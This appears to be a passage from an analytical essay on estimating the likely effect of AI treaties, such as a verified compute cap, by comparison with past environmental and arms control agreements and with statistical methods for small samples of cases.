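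According to Poirier and Hoffman, the published review converted results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A 2 per cent cut with a standard error of 0.5 has a Z of 4, while a 40 per cent cut with a standard error of 20 has a Z of only 2. An analyst can use Z-statistics to judge whether treaties have any effect, but cannot convert them back into a share of harm removed. The largest reference class available therefore does not provide the quantity the minister asked for.

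An average effect close to zero doesn't show that the treaties in the other areas failed. The treaties may have done nothing, their good and bad results may have cancelled out, or the studies may have been too imprecise to detect a real effect. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which is more cautious than the paper's title.

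Europe's air pollution treaties show how much the method of evaluation matters. Earlier studies had found that the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur had no effect on emissions. A study summarised by the London School of Economics compared the countries that ratified it with a synthetic control group, a weighted mix of other countries used to estimate what emissions would have been without the treaty. Ten years on, the members' sulphur dioxide emissions were on average 22 per cent lower than the control group's. The equivalent figures were 18 per cent for nitrogen oxides under the Sofia Protocol and 20 per cent for volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog, under the Geneva Protocol.

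Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, had already found an effect for the Sofia Protocol by a different method. They used data on 25 European countries from 1980 to 1996 to compare the change in emissions in countries that ratified it with the change in countries that did not. Emissions in ratifying countries fell about 2.4 per cent a year more than they would have without the treaty. Over ten years that compounds to about 22 per cent, close to the LSE figure.

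These results show that two analysts relying on careful research can reach quite different priors if one starts from "environmental treaties" and the other from "European air pollution protocols". The results don't refute the review, which covered more than air pollution.

People already use the review to judge proposals. Hoffman himself applied it to the talks on pandemics and plastic pollution, and he thought countries that wanted those treaties to matter would push for enforcement. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites it as a reason to doubt that a vaccine treaty without enforcement would work, but still calls an international treaty essential. These views are consistent because a treaty that is unlikely to succeed can be worth attempting if success would save enough lives.

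### Three AI agreements

The choice of comparison class matters more for some AI agreements than for others. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

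Only one government signed the accord, so it is not a treaty, and the 53 treaties are a poor comparison. Voluntary codes are closer. In 2010 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a code on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews conducted in four rich countries eleven months and four years after the code was adopted. Both times, most of the people interviewed said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. A single code is weak evidence, and governments may respond to a voluntary code differently from companies that fear regulation. Still, it suggests starting with a low estimate for the accord and raising it if there is evidence that auditors have stopped something.

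The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is harder to place. It requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to report on what they have done, but it provides no penalties. As a human rights treaty without enforcement, it belongs with the 28 treaties that had no significant intended effect.

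The AI convention is also a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Earlier examples include the Vienna Convention of 1985, which was followed two years later by the Montreal Protocol, and the WHO's tobacco convention. Members of the tobacco convention adopted a protocol on smuggling in 2012, which took effect in 2018 (*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*). Uruguay also relied on the convention to defend its tobacco rules before a tribunal, a benefit that would barely show in worldwide smoking figures. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues analysed those figures and found that smoking did not fall any faster after the convention. The estimate for the AI convention should therefore be low for its first years and cover a very wide range after that, because its effect depends on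 protocols that nobody has written.

A verified compute cap could join at least four classes. The table shows how far apart the resulting estimates are.

| Agreement | Class | Record of the class | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary international codes | Little change in policy under one WHO code | Little or no effect |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights treaties without enforcement | No significant intended effect | Little or no effect |
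| Council of Europe convention | Framework conventions | Vienna led to deep cuts; tobacco use fell no faster | Small at first, then very uncertain |
| Compute cap | Security treaties among more than two countries | No significant intended effect | Little or no effect |
| Compute cap | European air pollution protocols | Emissions 18 to 22 per cent lower after ten years | About a fifth less of the restricted activity |
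| Compute cap | Enforced treaties outside trade and finance | Better results, from two treaties | Positive, of unknown size |
| Compute cap | American–Soviet arms treaties | Large cuts, with disputed baselines | Anywhere from slight to large |

An analyst who gave equal weight to "no effect" and "a fifth" would start at 10 per cent. With three-quarters of the weight on air pollution, the figure would be 15 per cent, and with a quarter it would be 5 per cent. These percentages refer to computing power in training runs, not to the harm that AI does.

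A compute cap resembles an air pollution protocol because it limits a quantity that inspectors can measure, and it resembles an arms control treaty because each side fears the other will gain an advantage by cheating. If agreements usually fail because of that fear, arms control is the better comparison class, even though its effects are harder to measure. An analyst who makes that judgement is reasoning about the details of AI, and so is using the inside view before looking up any numbers.

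### Why the Montreal Protocol cannot be the whole class

People often propose the Montreal Protocol as a model for an AI treaty because it worked. IISD, a Canadian research institute that reports on environmental talks, notes that many regard it as "the most effective environmental treaty in history". An analyst who picks the most successful of 50 treaties will get a high starting estimate of what an AI treaty would achieve, even if the other 49 achieved nothing.

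Anyone who had used the ozone treaty as the whole reference class for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases, would have been badly wrong about American support. Both treaties dealt with gases that spread through the whole atmosphere and do damage for decades. But according to Sunstein's comparison of the two protocols, the Senate approved the ozone treaty unanimously and Reagan ratified it gladly, while President George W. Bush opposed Kyoto because he expected it to seriously harm the American economy. Bush cited a 95–0 Senate vote as proof of a consensus against it.

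The reference-class problem remains even when the comparison uses a single treaty, because the Montreal Protocol itself belongs to several classes. It is an environmental treaty, but it also restricts trade with non-members. Whether it counts as an enforced treaty depends on the definition. The World Bank notes that countries that break its rules mainly get help complying, and lose their rights and privileges under the treaty only in extreme cases. Someone could therefore cite its success as evidence for penalties or for assistance.

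The Montreal Protocol can still be part of the comparison if the analyst first names the feature that makes it relevant and then includes every other treaty with that feature. If the feature is restricting trade with non-members, the analyst also has to include the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, whether or not it reduced dumping.

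## What a few selected cases can show

An analyst who includes only treaties that share a relevant feature, such as trade restrictions on non-members, may end up with three or four. Statistical methods for samples this small give very wide ranges. The treaties are also not a random sample, because failed proposals are missing and researchers prefer to study famous successes.

### One success in one case

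The simplest question to ask of a past treaty is whether it achieved its aim. If the Montreal Protocol is the only case and counts as a success, the success rate is 100 per cent, but nobody should conclude that the next treaty is certain to succeed. The mathematician Laplace proposed a remedy, the rule of succession, which Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains. The analyst starts by treating every possible success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, and then updates on the cases. After *s* successes in *n* cases,

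chance that the next case succeeds = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The effect is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one success and one failure.

One success in one case therefore gives an estimated success rate of 2/3, or 0.67. The range with a 95 per cent chance of containing the true rate runs from about 0.16 to 0.99, which rules out little except near-certain failure. Three successes in five cases give 4/7, or 0.57, with a range of about 0.22 to 0.88. The four extra cases reduce the width of the range only from 0.83 to 0.66. To estimate a success rate of around 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points, an analyst would need about 90 cases, more than the 53 treaties that Hoffman and colleagues could pool.

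### Five agreements between the same two powers

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, meaning that one treaty's success does not make another's more likely. Suppose the five cases are SALT I, SALT II, the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and that the analyst counts the last three as successes. All five were agreements between Washington and Moscow about nuclear missiles. When relations between the two governments were good, every agreement then in force was more likely to succeed.

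The agreements also led to one another. A foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study of early nuclear diplomacy, notes that the 1972 Moscow agreements were expected to lead to a second round of talks. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, credits SALT with helping to bring about later treaties that cut arsenals. If so, START I is partly a result of SALT, and treating the two as separate evidence counts some of the same diplomacy twice.

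Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of cases. If every pair of cases has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means that their outcomes are unrelated and 1 means that they always match, then

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With five cases and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of cases is 5 / 3, or about 1.7. Three successes in five then count as one success in 1.7 cases. The estimate falls only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.55, but the range widens to about 0.11 to 0.94, almost as wide as the range from a single case.

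More agreements between Washington and Moscow would add little information. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent cases can never exceed 2, however many treaties they sign. Nobody has measured the correlation, and 0.5 is only an illustration. At 0.2 the five agreements would count as 2.8 independent cases, and at 0.8 as only 1.2. An agreement from outside the relationship, even a minor one, could easily add more information than a sixth between the same two governments.

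### The average treaty and the next one

A count of successes doesn't show how much each treaty achieved. If the effects have been measured, an analyst can average them, but the minister wants to know the effect of one new treaty, which may be far from the average.

*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) drew attention to this difference in medical research. Random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies from study to study around a mean. Readers often take the estimated mean for "the overall effect", but a mean can be known precisely even when individual effects vary widely. To show this, the paper compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients with 80 invented studies whose results varied widely. The estimated mean and its margin of error were identical in both sets.

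For the next case Higgins and colleagues proposed a prediction interval, a range for the true effect in a new study. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* prints the formula:

mean ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and SE is the standard error of the mean. The multiplier *t* is read from a standard statistical table using the number of studies minus two. In fourteen studies of how easily people with eating disorders switch between tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the average difference from healthy people was 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations. The interval for the next study's difference was −0.01 to 0.74, so that difference might not be above zero even though the average clearly was.

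Suppose that three treaties removed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the harm they addressed, and researchers measured each effect perfectly. The mean effect is 0.5 and τ is 0.3. The standard error of the mean is 0.3 / √3, or 0.17, and *t* for three cases is 12.7. The interval for the next treaty is therefore 0.5 ± 4.4, or −3.9 to 4.9. With only two treaties, the interval is undefined because the number of cases minus two is zero.

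Taken literally, the interval runs from a treaty that makes the harm nearly five times as large to one that removes nearly five times the original harm. The upper end is impossible, but the formula produces it because it assumes a normal distribution, which has no limits. In practice, the three cases alone do not rule out any possible effect.

The next table shows how the interval changes as the number of treaties grows, if their mean effect and spread stay the same and there is again no measurement error.

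| Number of treaties | *t* | 95% interval for the next treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | −3.90 to 4.90 |
| 5 | 3.18 | −0.55 to 1.55 |
| 10 | 2.31 | −0.23 to 1.23 |
| 30 | 2.05 | −0.12 to 1.12 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | −0.09 to 1.09 |

Most of the narrowing in the interval comes from the first ten treaties. After that, nearly all of the remaining width is due to real differences between treaties, which extra cases do not reduce. An analyst could narrow the interval further only by explaining why some treaties removed 80 per cent of the harm and others removed 20 per cent.

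The formula is rough. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of *t* an ad hoc modification. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that the method relies on a large-sample approximation, which is a weakness when there are few studies. So there is no reason to trust the exact figures of −3.9 and 4.9. A different method might give a narrower range for three treaties, but only by adding assumptions, such as that no treaty increases the harm.

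The interval also applies only to a new case that is exchangeable with the old ones. Higgins and colleagues use this term for the judgement that the effects may differ but nobody can tell in advance which will be larger. Someone who already believes that a compute cap would be harder to enforce than a missile treaty has rejected that judgement, so the interval does not apply to the cap without some adjustment.

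### How well similar programmes predict one another

Researchers have had few chances to check predictions about treaties, but many to check predictions about development aid, because charities and governments run similar programmes in many places and measure the effects. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) studied how far results carry over from one programme to another of the same type, and found that effects varied a great deal.

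According to Collins, in *Generalisability*, a guide to behavioural trials, the published paper reviewed 635 papers on 20 types of programme. In 61 per cent of cases, a study's result correctly predicted whether a similar programme would help or harm, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A simple prediction of the size of the effect was wrong by about 249 per cent. Vivalt's 2019 slides give slightly better figures for an earlier version of the work. The predicted direction was right 67 per cent of the time in the median case, and the typical error was 2.15 times the mean effect.

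The slides also show that some programmes were much more predictable than others. Researchers could predict the direction of the effect at least 90 per cent of the time for bed nets and malaria, for cash payments tied to school enrolment, and for text-message reminders and attendance. For most outcomes of small loans and financial education, they did only slightly better than chance. Sampling error accounted for 9 per cent of the variation, so larger studies would have removed little of it.

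The published paper found that accounting for study characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation in programmes' effects. For instance, programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. In the slides, the best single factor explained about two-thirds of the variation in how deworming affected children's weight, but only about a fifth of the variation in how conditional cash payments affected enrolment.

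According to an online forum discussion of the findings, the economist Rachel Glennerster thinks the problem is much smaller than Vivalt concludes and doubts Vivalt's way of measuring it. In a reply there, Vivalt wrote that a result from Kenya "does not even generalize to Kenya very well", and suspected that small details of implementation often matter more than the setting.

The effects of treaties probably predict one another no better than those of aid programmes do, because two cash-payment programmes have much more in common than a ban on missiles and a limit on CFCs. The direction of a treaty's effect might be easier to predict, if few treaties do harm, but the size is unlikely to be. Researchers have also measured treaty effects in very different ways, using both expert opinion and a synthetic control group for sulphur alone. *Sign congruence, external validity and replication* shows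 that two studies need essentially the same design before comparing their results can reveal whether an effect carries over. So when two treaties appear to have different effects, part of the difference may come from the methods.

### Proposals that left no effect to measure

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for the international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission, as Williams (2005) recounts for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. The plan called for intrusive inspections in return for an American promise to eventually give up nuclear weapons. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay that looks for lessons for AI, the United States and the Soviet Union haggled until 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, and the IAEA, a much weaker body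 than Baruch had proposed, began work in 1957.

The Baruch Plan never became a treaty, so no country had to obey it and it has no measurable effect like the ozone treaty's. A review of treaty effects would rightly leave it out. But a minister deciding whether to spend five years negotiating a compute cap is deciding whether to make a proposal, and the Baruch Plan is one of the most relevant proposals on record because it concerned a powerful new technology that one country led and its rival wanted.

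Counting failed attempts can greatly lower a success rate. Three successes among five concluded treaties gave an estimate of 0.57. If governments also proposed five treaties that came to nothing, the record is three successes in ten attempts, and the estimate falls to 4/12, or 0.33, with a range of about 0.11 to 0.61. With fifteen failed proposals, it would be 4/22, or 0.18. The concluded treaties' results are the same in all three calculations, but the lower figures estimate how often attempts succeed rather than how often concluded treaties do.

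Nobody knows how many attempts have failed, as Guest discovered when he looked for data on proposals. It is also difficult to decide what counts as an attempt. The Baruch Plan was a formal proposal that governments debated for years, while other ideas got no further than a speech. An analyst who counts every speech could push the success rate close to zero. Estimating the chance of an agreement separately doesn't solve the problem, because that estimate needs evidence too.

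Studying the history of a failed proposal may be more useful than counting it in a success rate. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons on governing powerful technologies from the years 1944 to 1951. One lesson is that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. This is relevant to deciding whether to propose an AI treaty, but it doesn't help estimate how large the treaty's effect would be.

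Selection continues after governments have signed, because researchers choose which treaties to value. Economists have valued the Montreal Protocol repeatedly, and a forgotten treaty is unlikely to get the same attention. Suppose that ten treaties reduced the harm they addressed by 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. The average is 10 per cent. If researchers value only the three most successful, the published average is 30 per cent. The published effects also vary less than the full set, with a standard deviation of 10 points instead of about 15, so an analyst who relied on them would be too confident as well as too optimistic.

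Research in behavioural science shows how large such a bias can be. DellaVigna and Linos, whose work Collins describes, compared trials of "nudges" (small changes that encourage a choice, such as a reworded letter) published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American nudge units. The nudges in the journal trials raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the units' trials. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70 per cent of the difference. Nobody can make the same comparison for treaties, because there is no complete record that includes the unstudied ones.

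### Counting dissimilar cases for less

An analyst who doubts that old treaties resemble an AI treaty can still use them by counting each one as a fraction of a case. Suppose that eight of ten past treaties succeeded. If each counts as a full case, the rule of succession gives 9/12, or 0.75, with a range of about 0.48 to 0.94. If each counts as a tenth of a case, the ten treaties add up to one case with 0.8 successes, and the estimate is 1.8/3, or 0.60, with a range of about 0.11 to 0.97.

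The discount rightly makes the range almost as wide as it would be with no evidence. But the weight of a tenth is a judgement. At half weight the estimate would be 0.71, and at a hundredth it would be 0.51. There are no data on past AI treaties from which to calculate the right weight, so analysts who agree on every fact about the old treaties can still disagree about the weight.

Discounting also pulls the estimate towards the analyst's prior. The uniform prior has a mean of 0.5, so a heavy discount moves the estimate towards even odds. This is not necessarily cautious, because even odds could be far too optimistic for a treaty that would restrain a valuable technology in rival countries.

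### Borrowing from other classes

Statisticians have a less arbitrary way to combine groups of cases, called partial pooling. Instead of treating European air pollution protocols as a class of their own, or merging them with all other treaties, the analyst moves the estimate for the class part of the way towards the general average. The formula in Vivalt's slides, with classes of treaty in place of studies, is

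pooled estimate = (class estimate / σ² + general average / τ²) / (1 / σ² + 1 / τ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the class estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between classes. Suppose air pollution protocols are estimated to cut emissions by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 10 points, and the average for all classes is 5 per cent. If τ is also 10 points, the pooled estimate is 12.5 per cent. It rises to 17 per cent if τ is 20 points and falls to 8 per cent if τ is 5, because the overall average is a poorer guide to any one class when the classes differ more.

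This has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's rule for combining an impression with a class average, but here the analyst can calculate the weight *r* from data, as τ² / (τ² + σ²). With four or five classes of treaty, however, any estimate of τ will be poor. The classes must also be exchangeable. If the analyst already expects trade treaties to do better than human rights treaties, Higgins and colleagues would have the model adjust for that difference first and pool only what remains.

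Partial pooling is most useful for a class with a few noisy results. AI treaties have no results, so their pooled estimate is the general average, here 5 per cent, and its uncertainty is at least as large as the whole spread between classes. Vivalt argues on her website that this kind of spread determines how well past results predict a new setting. For a compute cap, pooling therefore gives the prediction interval again.

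### Choosing a starting probability

Davidson faced a similar shortage of cases when forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Nobody had built AGI, so he had no successes to count. He asked what someone should have believed in 2021 if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI.

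Laplace's rule, applied to 64 years of failure, gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20 per cent for the period to 2036. Davidson thought this was too high because the rule implies a 50 per cent chance of success in the very first year of research. He replaced that assumption with a "first-trial probability" chosen by common sense and from reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He called the result a semi-informative prior. In its simplest version, with a first-trial probability of 1/*X*,

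chance that the next trial succeeds = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + *X*)

If *X* is 2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice was 300, which gives about a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. He also varied how quickly evidence should change the estimate, when to start counting, and what counts as a trial. Defining a trial by growth in computing power instead of by calendar years raised the central estimate from 4 to 15 per cent. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, with plausible alternatives from 1 to 18 per cent. He described the choice of reference classes as highly subjective.

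The same formula works for treaties. The next table compares Laplace's starting probability of a half with a more pessimistic one of a tenth, which is invented for illustration.

| Record of past treaties | Estimate starting from 1/2 | Estimate starting from 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One success in one | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Three in five | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Eight in ten | 0.75 | 0.45 |
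| Eight in ten, at a tenth of their weight | 0.60 | 0.16 |

Changing the starting probability moves every estimate by at least 0.3, while discounting the ten treaties in the last row moves the estimate by 0.15 in one column and 0.29 in the other. An analyst who presents such a forecast should therefore state the starting probability first, because a reader who disagrees with it will find the rest of the forecast of little use.

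A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, called the approach useless, objecting that a "first trial" of building AGI is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. The objection has less force for treaties, because a formal proposal is a fairly definite, dated event. But the estimate still depends on what the analyst counts as a trial. Under Laplace's rule, the Baruch Plan lowers the estimated chance of success to 1/3 if it counts as one failed proposal, and to 1/5 if each of its three years of talks counts as a failure.

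Davidson's method also forecasts whether something will happen, such as the arrival of AGI, but a treaty can succeed to any degree. To use the method, the analyst has to define success, for example as cutting the harm by at least a third, and then estimate the chance of reaching that threshold. A compute cap with a 27 per cent chance of reaching it might be expected to prevent a tenth of the harm or a quarter of it, depending on how far successful treaties exceed the threshold and how much unsuccessful ones achieve.

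## How AI risks differ from pollutants and warheads

Anyone who counts the Montreal Protocol as a tenth of a case is judging how much CFCs have in common with AI. That judgement depends mostly on problem structure, the features that make cooperation easy or hard, such as the number of producers, the availability of substitutes and the ease of detecting cheats. Hatz showed that an analogy can be instructive even when these features differ. An effect size transfers less reliably, because any of these differences can change it.

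### Why effects depend on the problem

A treaty may perform well because its drafters were skilful or because its problem was easy. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, argues that researchers cannot tell which treaties worked better until they separate these two explanations. He cites a comparison in which the convention on trade in endangered species was much harder to enforce than the ozone treaty, partly because millions of people could trade illegally in wildlife, while a limited number of factories made ozone-depleting chemicals.

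Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible treaty could cut one pollutant by 60 per cent and another by 20 per cent. If actual treaties cut them by 30 and 15 per cent, the first treaty has the larger effect but achieves half of what was possible, while the second achieves three-quarters. The average cut is 22.5 per cent, which is more than any treaty could achieve for the second pollutant, the harder one to cut.

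Statisticians usually handle a feature like this by comparing only cases that share it. Mitchell saw a further obstacle because the problem a treaty addresses also influences its design. Negotiators write careful monitoring rules when they expect cheating, and offer money when they think poorer members lack the means to comply. If the problem completely determined the design, treaties on similar problems would all look alike, and no comparison could show what the design contributed.

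Mitchell thought negotiators have real but limited choices, so he recommended comparing treaties on closely related problems. His example was tuna fishing on the high seas, which eight multilateral agreements cover. Governments have not yet concluded any treaty that limits frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

The problem a treaty addresses also determines what counts as success. The ozone treaty succeeds if CFC use falls and stays down. A fishing agreement succeeds if the catch falls while the stock recovers, then rises above what overfishing would have allowed. A compute cap like the one Finke proposed, which includes conditions for relaxing it, is closer to the fishing agreement. An analyst who judged it by the ozone treaty's standard would give the highest score to a cap that stayed in place long after the danger had passed.

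### Three problems side by side

| Feature | CFCs | Strategic warheads | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit a treaty can limit | Tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Operations in a training run, or chips |
| Producers | A limited number of factories | Mainly two governments | A few leading companies, with others behind them |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals, within a few years | Weapons outside the treaty | Better algorithms, or more computing power after training |
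| Private benefit of the restricted activity | Modest: cheap cooling, foams and sprays | Security against a rival | Possibly enormous profits and military power |
| Ease of detection | Fairly easy at the factory | Satellites can see silos; counting warheads takes inspectors | Large data centres are visible; what their chips compute is not |
| Agreement on the harm | Strong from 1988 | Strong about war, weak about whether fewer warheads prevent it | Weak |
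| Time between act and harm | Decades | Minutes once a war starts, which may never happen | Anything from days to many years |

The row on substitutes doesn't show that good substitutes, which helped the ozone treaty, would undermine a compute cap. Mitchell notes that states may ban a harmful activity when alternatives are available at a reasonable cost, and otherwise only restrain its growth. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas produced it, so a good substitute for CFCs gave them what they wanted without the damage. A company that trains a frontier model wants the most capable system it can get. Its substitutes for training compute are other ways of building that system, so they bring back the danger.

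Developers already use one such substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they can improve a model's answers by applying more computing power when people use it. A cap on training runs would still allow this.

The delay between act and harm also matters. The first ozone controls were weak, but the damage built up slowly enough for the parties to review the science and tighten the controls in time. The parties to a weak first AI treaty might also have time to strengthen it if the harm is gradual, but renegotiation would come too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

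### Harms without a common unit

The ozone treaty was meant to bring benefits ranging from fewer skin cancers to larger harvests, all of which come from reducing the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground. Less CFC in the atmosphere means less of this light, so a cut in CFCs that brings one of these benefits brings the others too. CFCs also warm the climate, so the same cut reduces warming.

AI can do harm in more varied ways than pollutants or warheads. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the risks by cause. People may misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen. Humans may lose control of a misaligned system. Other risks, such as mass unemployment, arise without anyone intending harm as AI spreads through the economy. The paper treats accidents as making all the other risks worse.

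A compute cap would reduce some of these harms more than others. It would restrict the training of more capable systems, the main concern of people who fear losing control of AI, but it would not stop a criminal from using an existing model or an employer from replacing staff with one.

Suppose the cap would remove half of the expected harm from loss of control, a tenth of the harm from misuse, and none of the harm from unemployment. One analyst thinks loss of control makes up 80 per cent of the total harm, and misuse and unemployment 10 per cent each. For this analyst, the cap removes 41 per cent of the harm (0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 10). Another analyst puts loss of control at 10 per cent, misuse at 40 and unemployment at 50, and gets 9 per cent. The two agree on what the treaty would do but disagree about how to weigh a lost job against a small chance of catastrophe, and past treaties provide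 no evidence on that.

Adding up separate estimates for each category of harm doesn't fully solve the problem, because the categories overlap. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of over 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit into just one category. If criminals stole a model and then lost control of it, the damage would count as both misuse and misalignment.

A cap could also increase some harms. Grey and Segerie list concentration of power as a risk, and a cap that stopped newcomers from catching up could entrench today's leading companies.

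### A unit that drifts

The Montreal Protocol weights each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage it does compared with the same mass of CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-113, for example, counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. Scientists may revise that figure slightly, but a tonne released 30 years from now will do about the same chemical damage as a tonne released today.

Operations in a training run have no such stability, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. If *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency and *t* the number of years, then

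effective computation permitted = cap × *g*^*t*

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap permits 27 times as much effective computation after three years. The annotated draft treaty limits a run to 10²⁴ operations. By then, a run at that limit would achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations when the treaty began. To keep the limit equally strict, the parties would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²² operations.

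A common estimate is that the computing power needed to match a given AI model's performance falls threefold a year, but estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a study from 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that matched earlier ones with less computing power. The reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, though the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

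*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain from algorithmic progress of about 3,360-fold over ten years, or about 2.2-fold a year. An earlier study had found 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. At 2023 levels of computing power, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. An average annual rate may therefore be a poor guide to the next three years, which could bring another such change or none.

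The next table shows what these rates would mean for a cap set at the size of today's largest training runs. It assumes that without the cap, the computing power used in such runs would grow fivefold a year, the recent trend according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It also assumes, for illustration, that a system becomes dangerous at 1,000 times today's effective computation.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective computation under the cap after three years | Years to the dangerous level without a cap | Years with a cap |
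|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 3× | 27× | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 6× | 216× | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 10× | 1,000× | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The cap delays the danger by seven years at the lowest rate and by a little over one at the highest. But its effect after three years, as a share of the no-treaty baseline, is the same in every row. Without the cap, developers would use 125 times as much computing power (5 × 5 × 5), so the cap reduces effective computation by 99 per cent. An analyst who compared that figure with the percentages for sulphur would rank the cap far above any air pollution treaty, even though it only postpones the danger.

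The calculation treats progress in algorithms as independent of the cap, which is probably wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that efficiency gains depend on scale. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over a decade may have been only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from hardware. A cap that kept training runs small could therefore slow algorithmic progress and gain more time than the table suggests. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI may soon automate much of the research on algorithms, which would speed up these gains.

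Chips also improve, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the computation they provide per dollar grows about 1.3-fold each year. Combined with threefold yearly progress in algorithms, this cuts the cost of training a given capability by a factor of 3.9 each year. A system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.7 million after three years. Many more organisations could afford it, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of chips.

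The threat from a single warhead also changes over time, since a more accurate missile makes the same warhead more useful against a silo. But it changes much more slowly than the threat from AI, and negotiators could ignore the change for the life of a treaty.

### How technology has affected arms control

Warheads may still be the better comparison in one respect, because AI treaties, like warhead treaties, would have to work between rivals who distrust each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They explain whether each limit succeeded by how desirable and how feasible it was. A limit is more desirable when the weapon has less military value and is seen as more horrible. Feasibility depends on whether the rules are clear, whether states can comply and check on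 each other, and how many states must take part.

States have been readier to give up chemical weapons than nuclear ones, even though nuclear weapons are more horrible, because chemical weapons are less useful. That is a discouraging precedent for an AI treaty if governments expect AI to bring a decisive advantage.

The record on feasibility is more mixed. Limits on how states could use submarines failed in wartime. The American–Soviet missile treaties restrained both sides despite having complicated rules. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to there being only two parties and partly to the rules applying in peacetime. A compute cap could also begin with two parties in peacetime. But Scharre and Lamberth warn that technical rules for a new technology quickly become outdated. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas but forgot about canisters, a loophole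 that Germany used in the First World War. A cap that covers training but not the computing power used afterwards could leave a similar gap.

Scharre and Lamberth judge success by whether states showed restraint, and do not estimate what would have happened without a treaty. Their review is therefore better evidence about compliance than about effect sizes. Nuclear treaties also involve unusually close verification. Baker counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in other fields of arms control since the Second World War. A prior based only on nuclear treaties probably overstates how readily states accept inspectors.

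States have a good reason to be wary of inspectors, as Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show with a model of two rivals. One might secretly arm, and the other wants to be able to check. More access for inspectors raises the chance of catching a cheat, but it also exposes other military secrets that the inspecting state could exploit. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if

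detection needed to deter cheating ≤ detection at the most access the inspected state can safely allow

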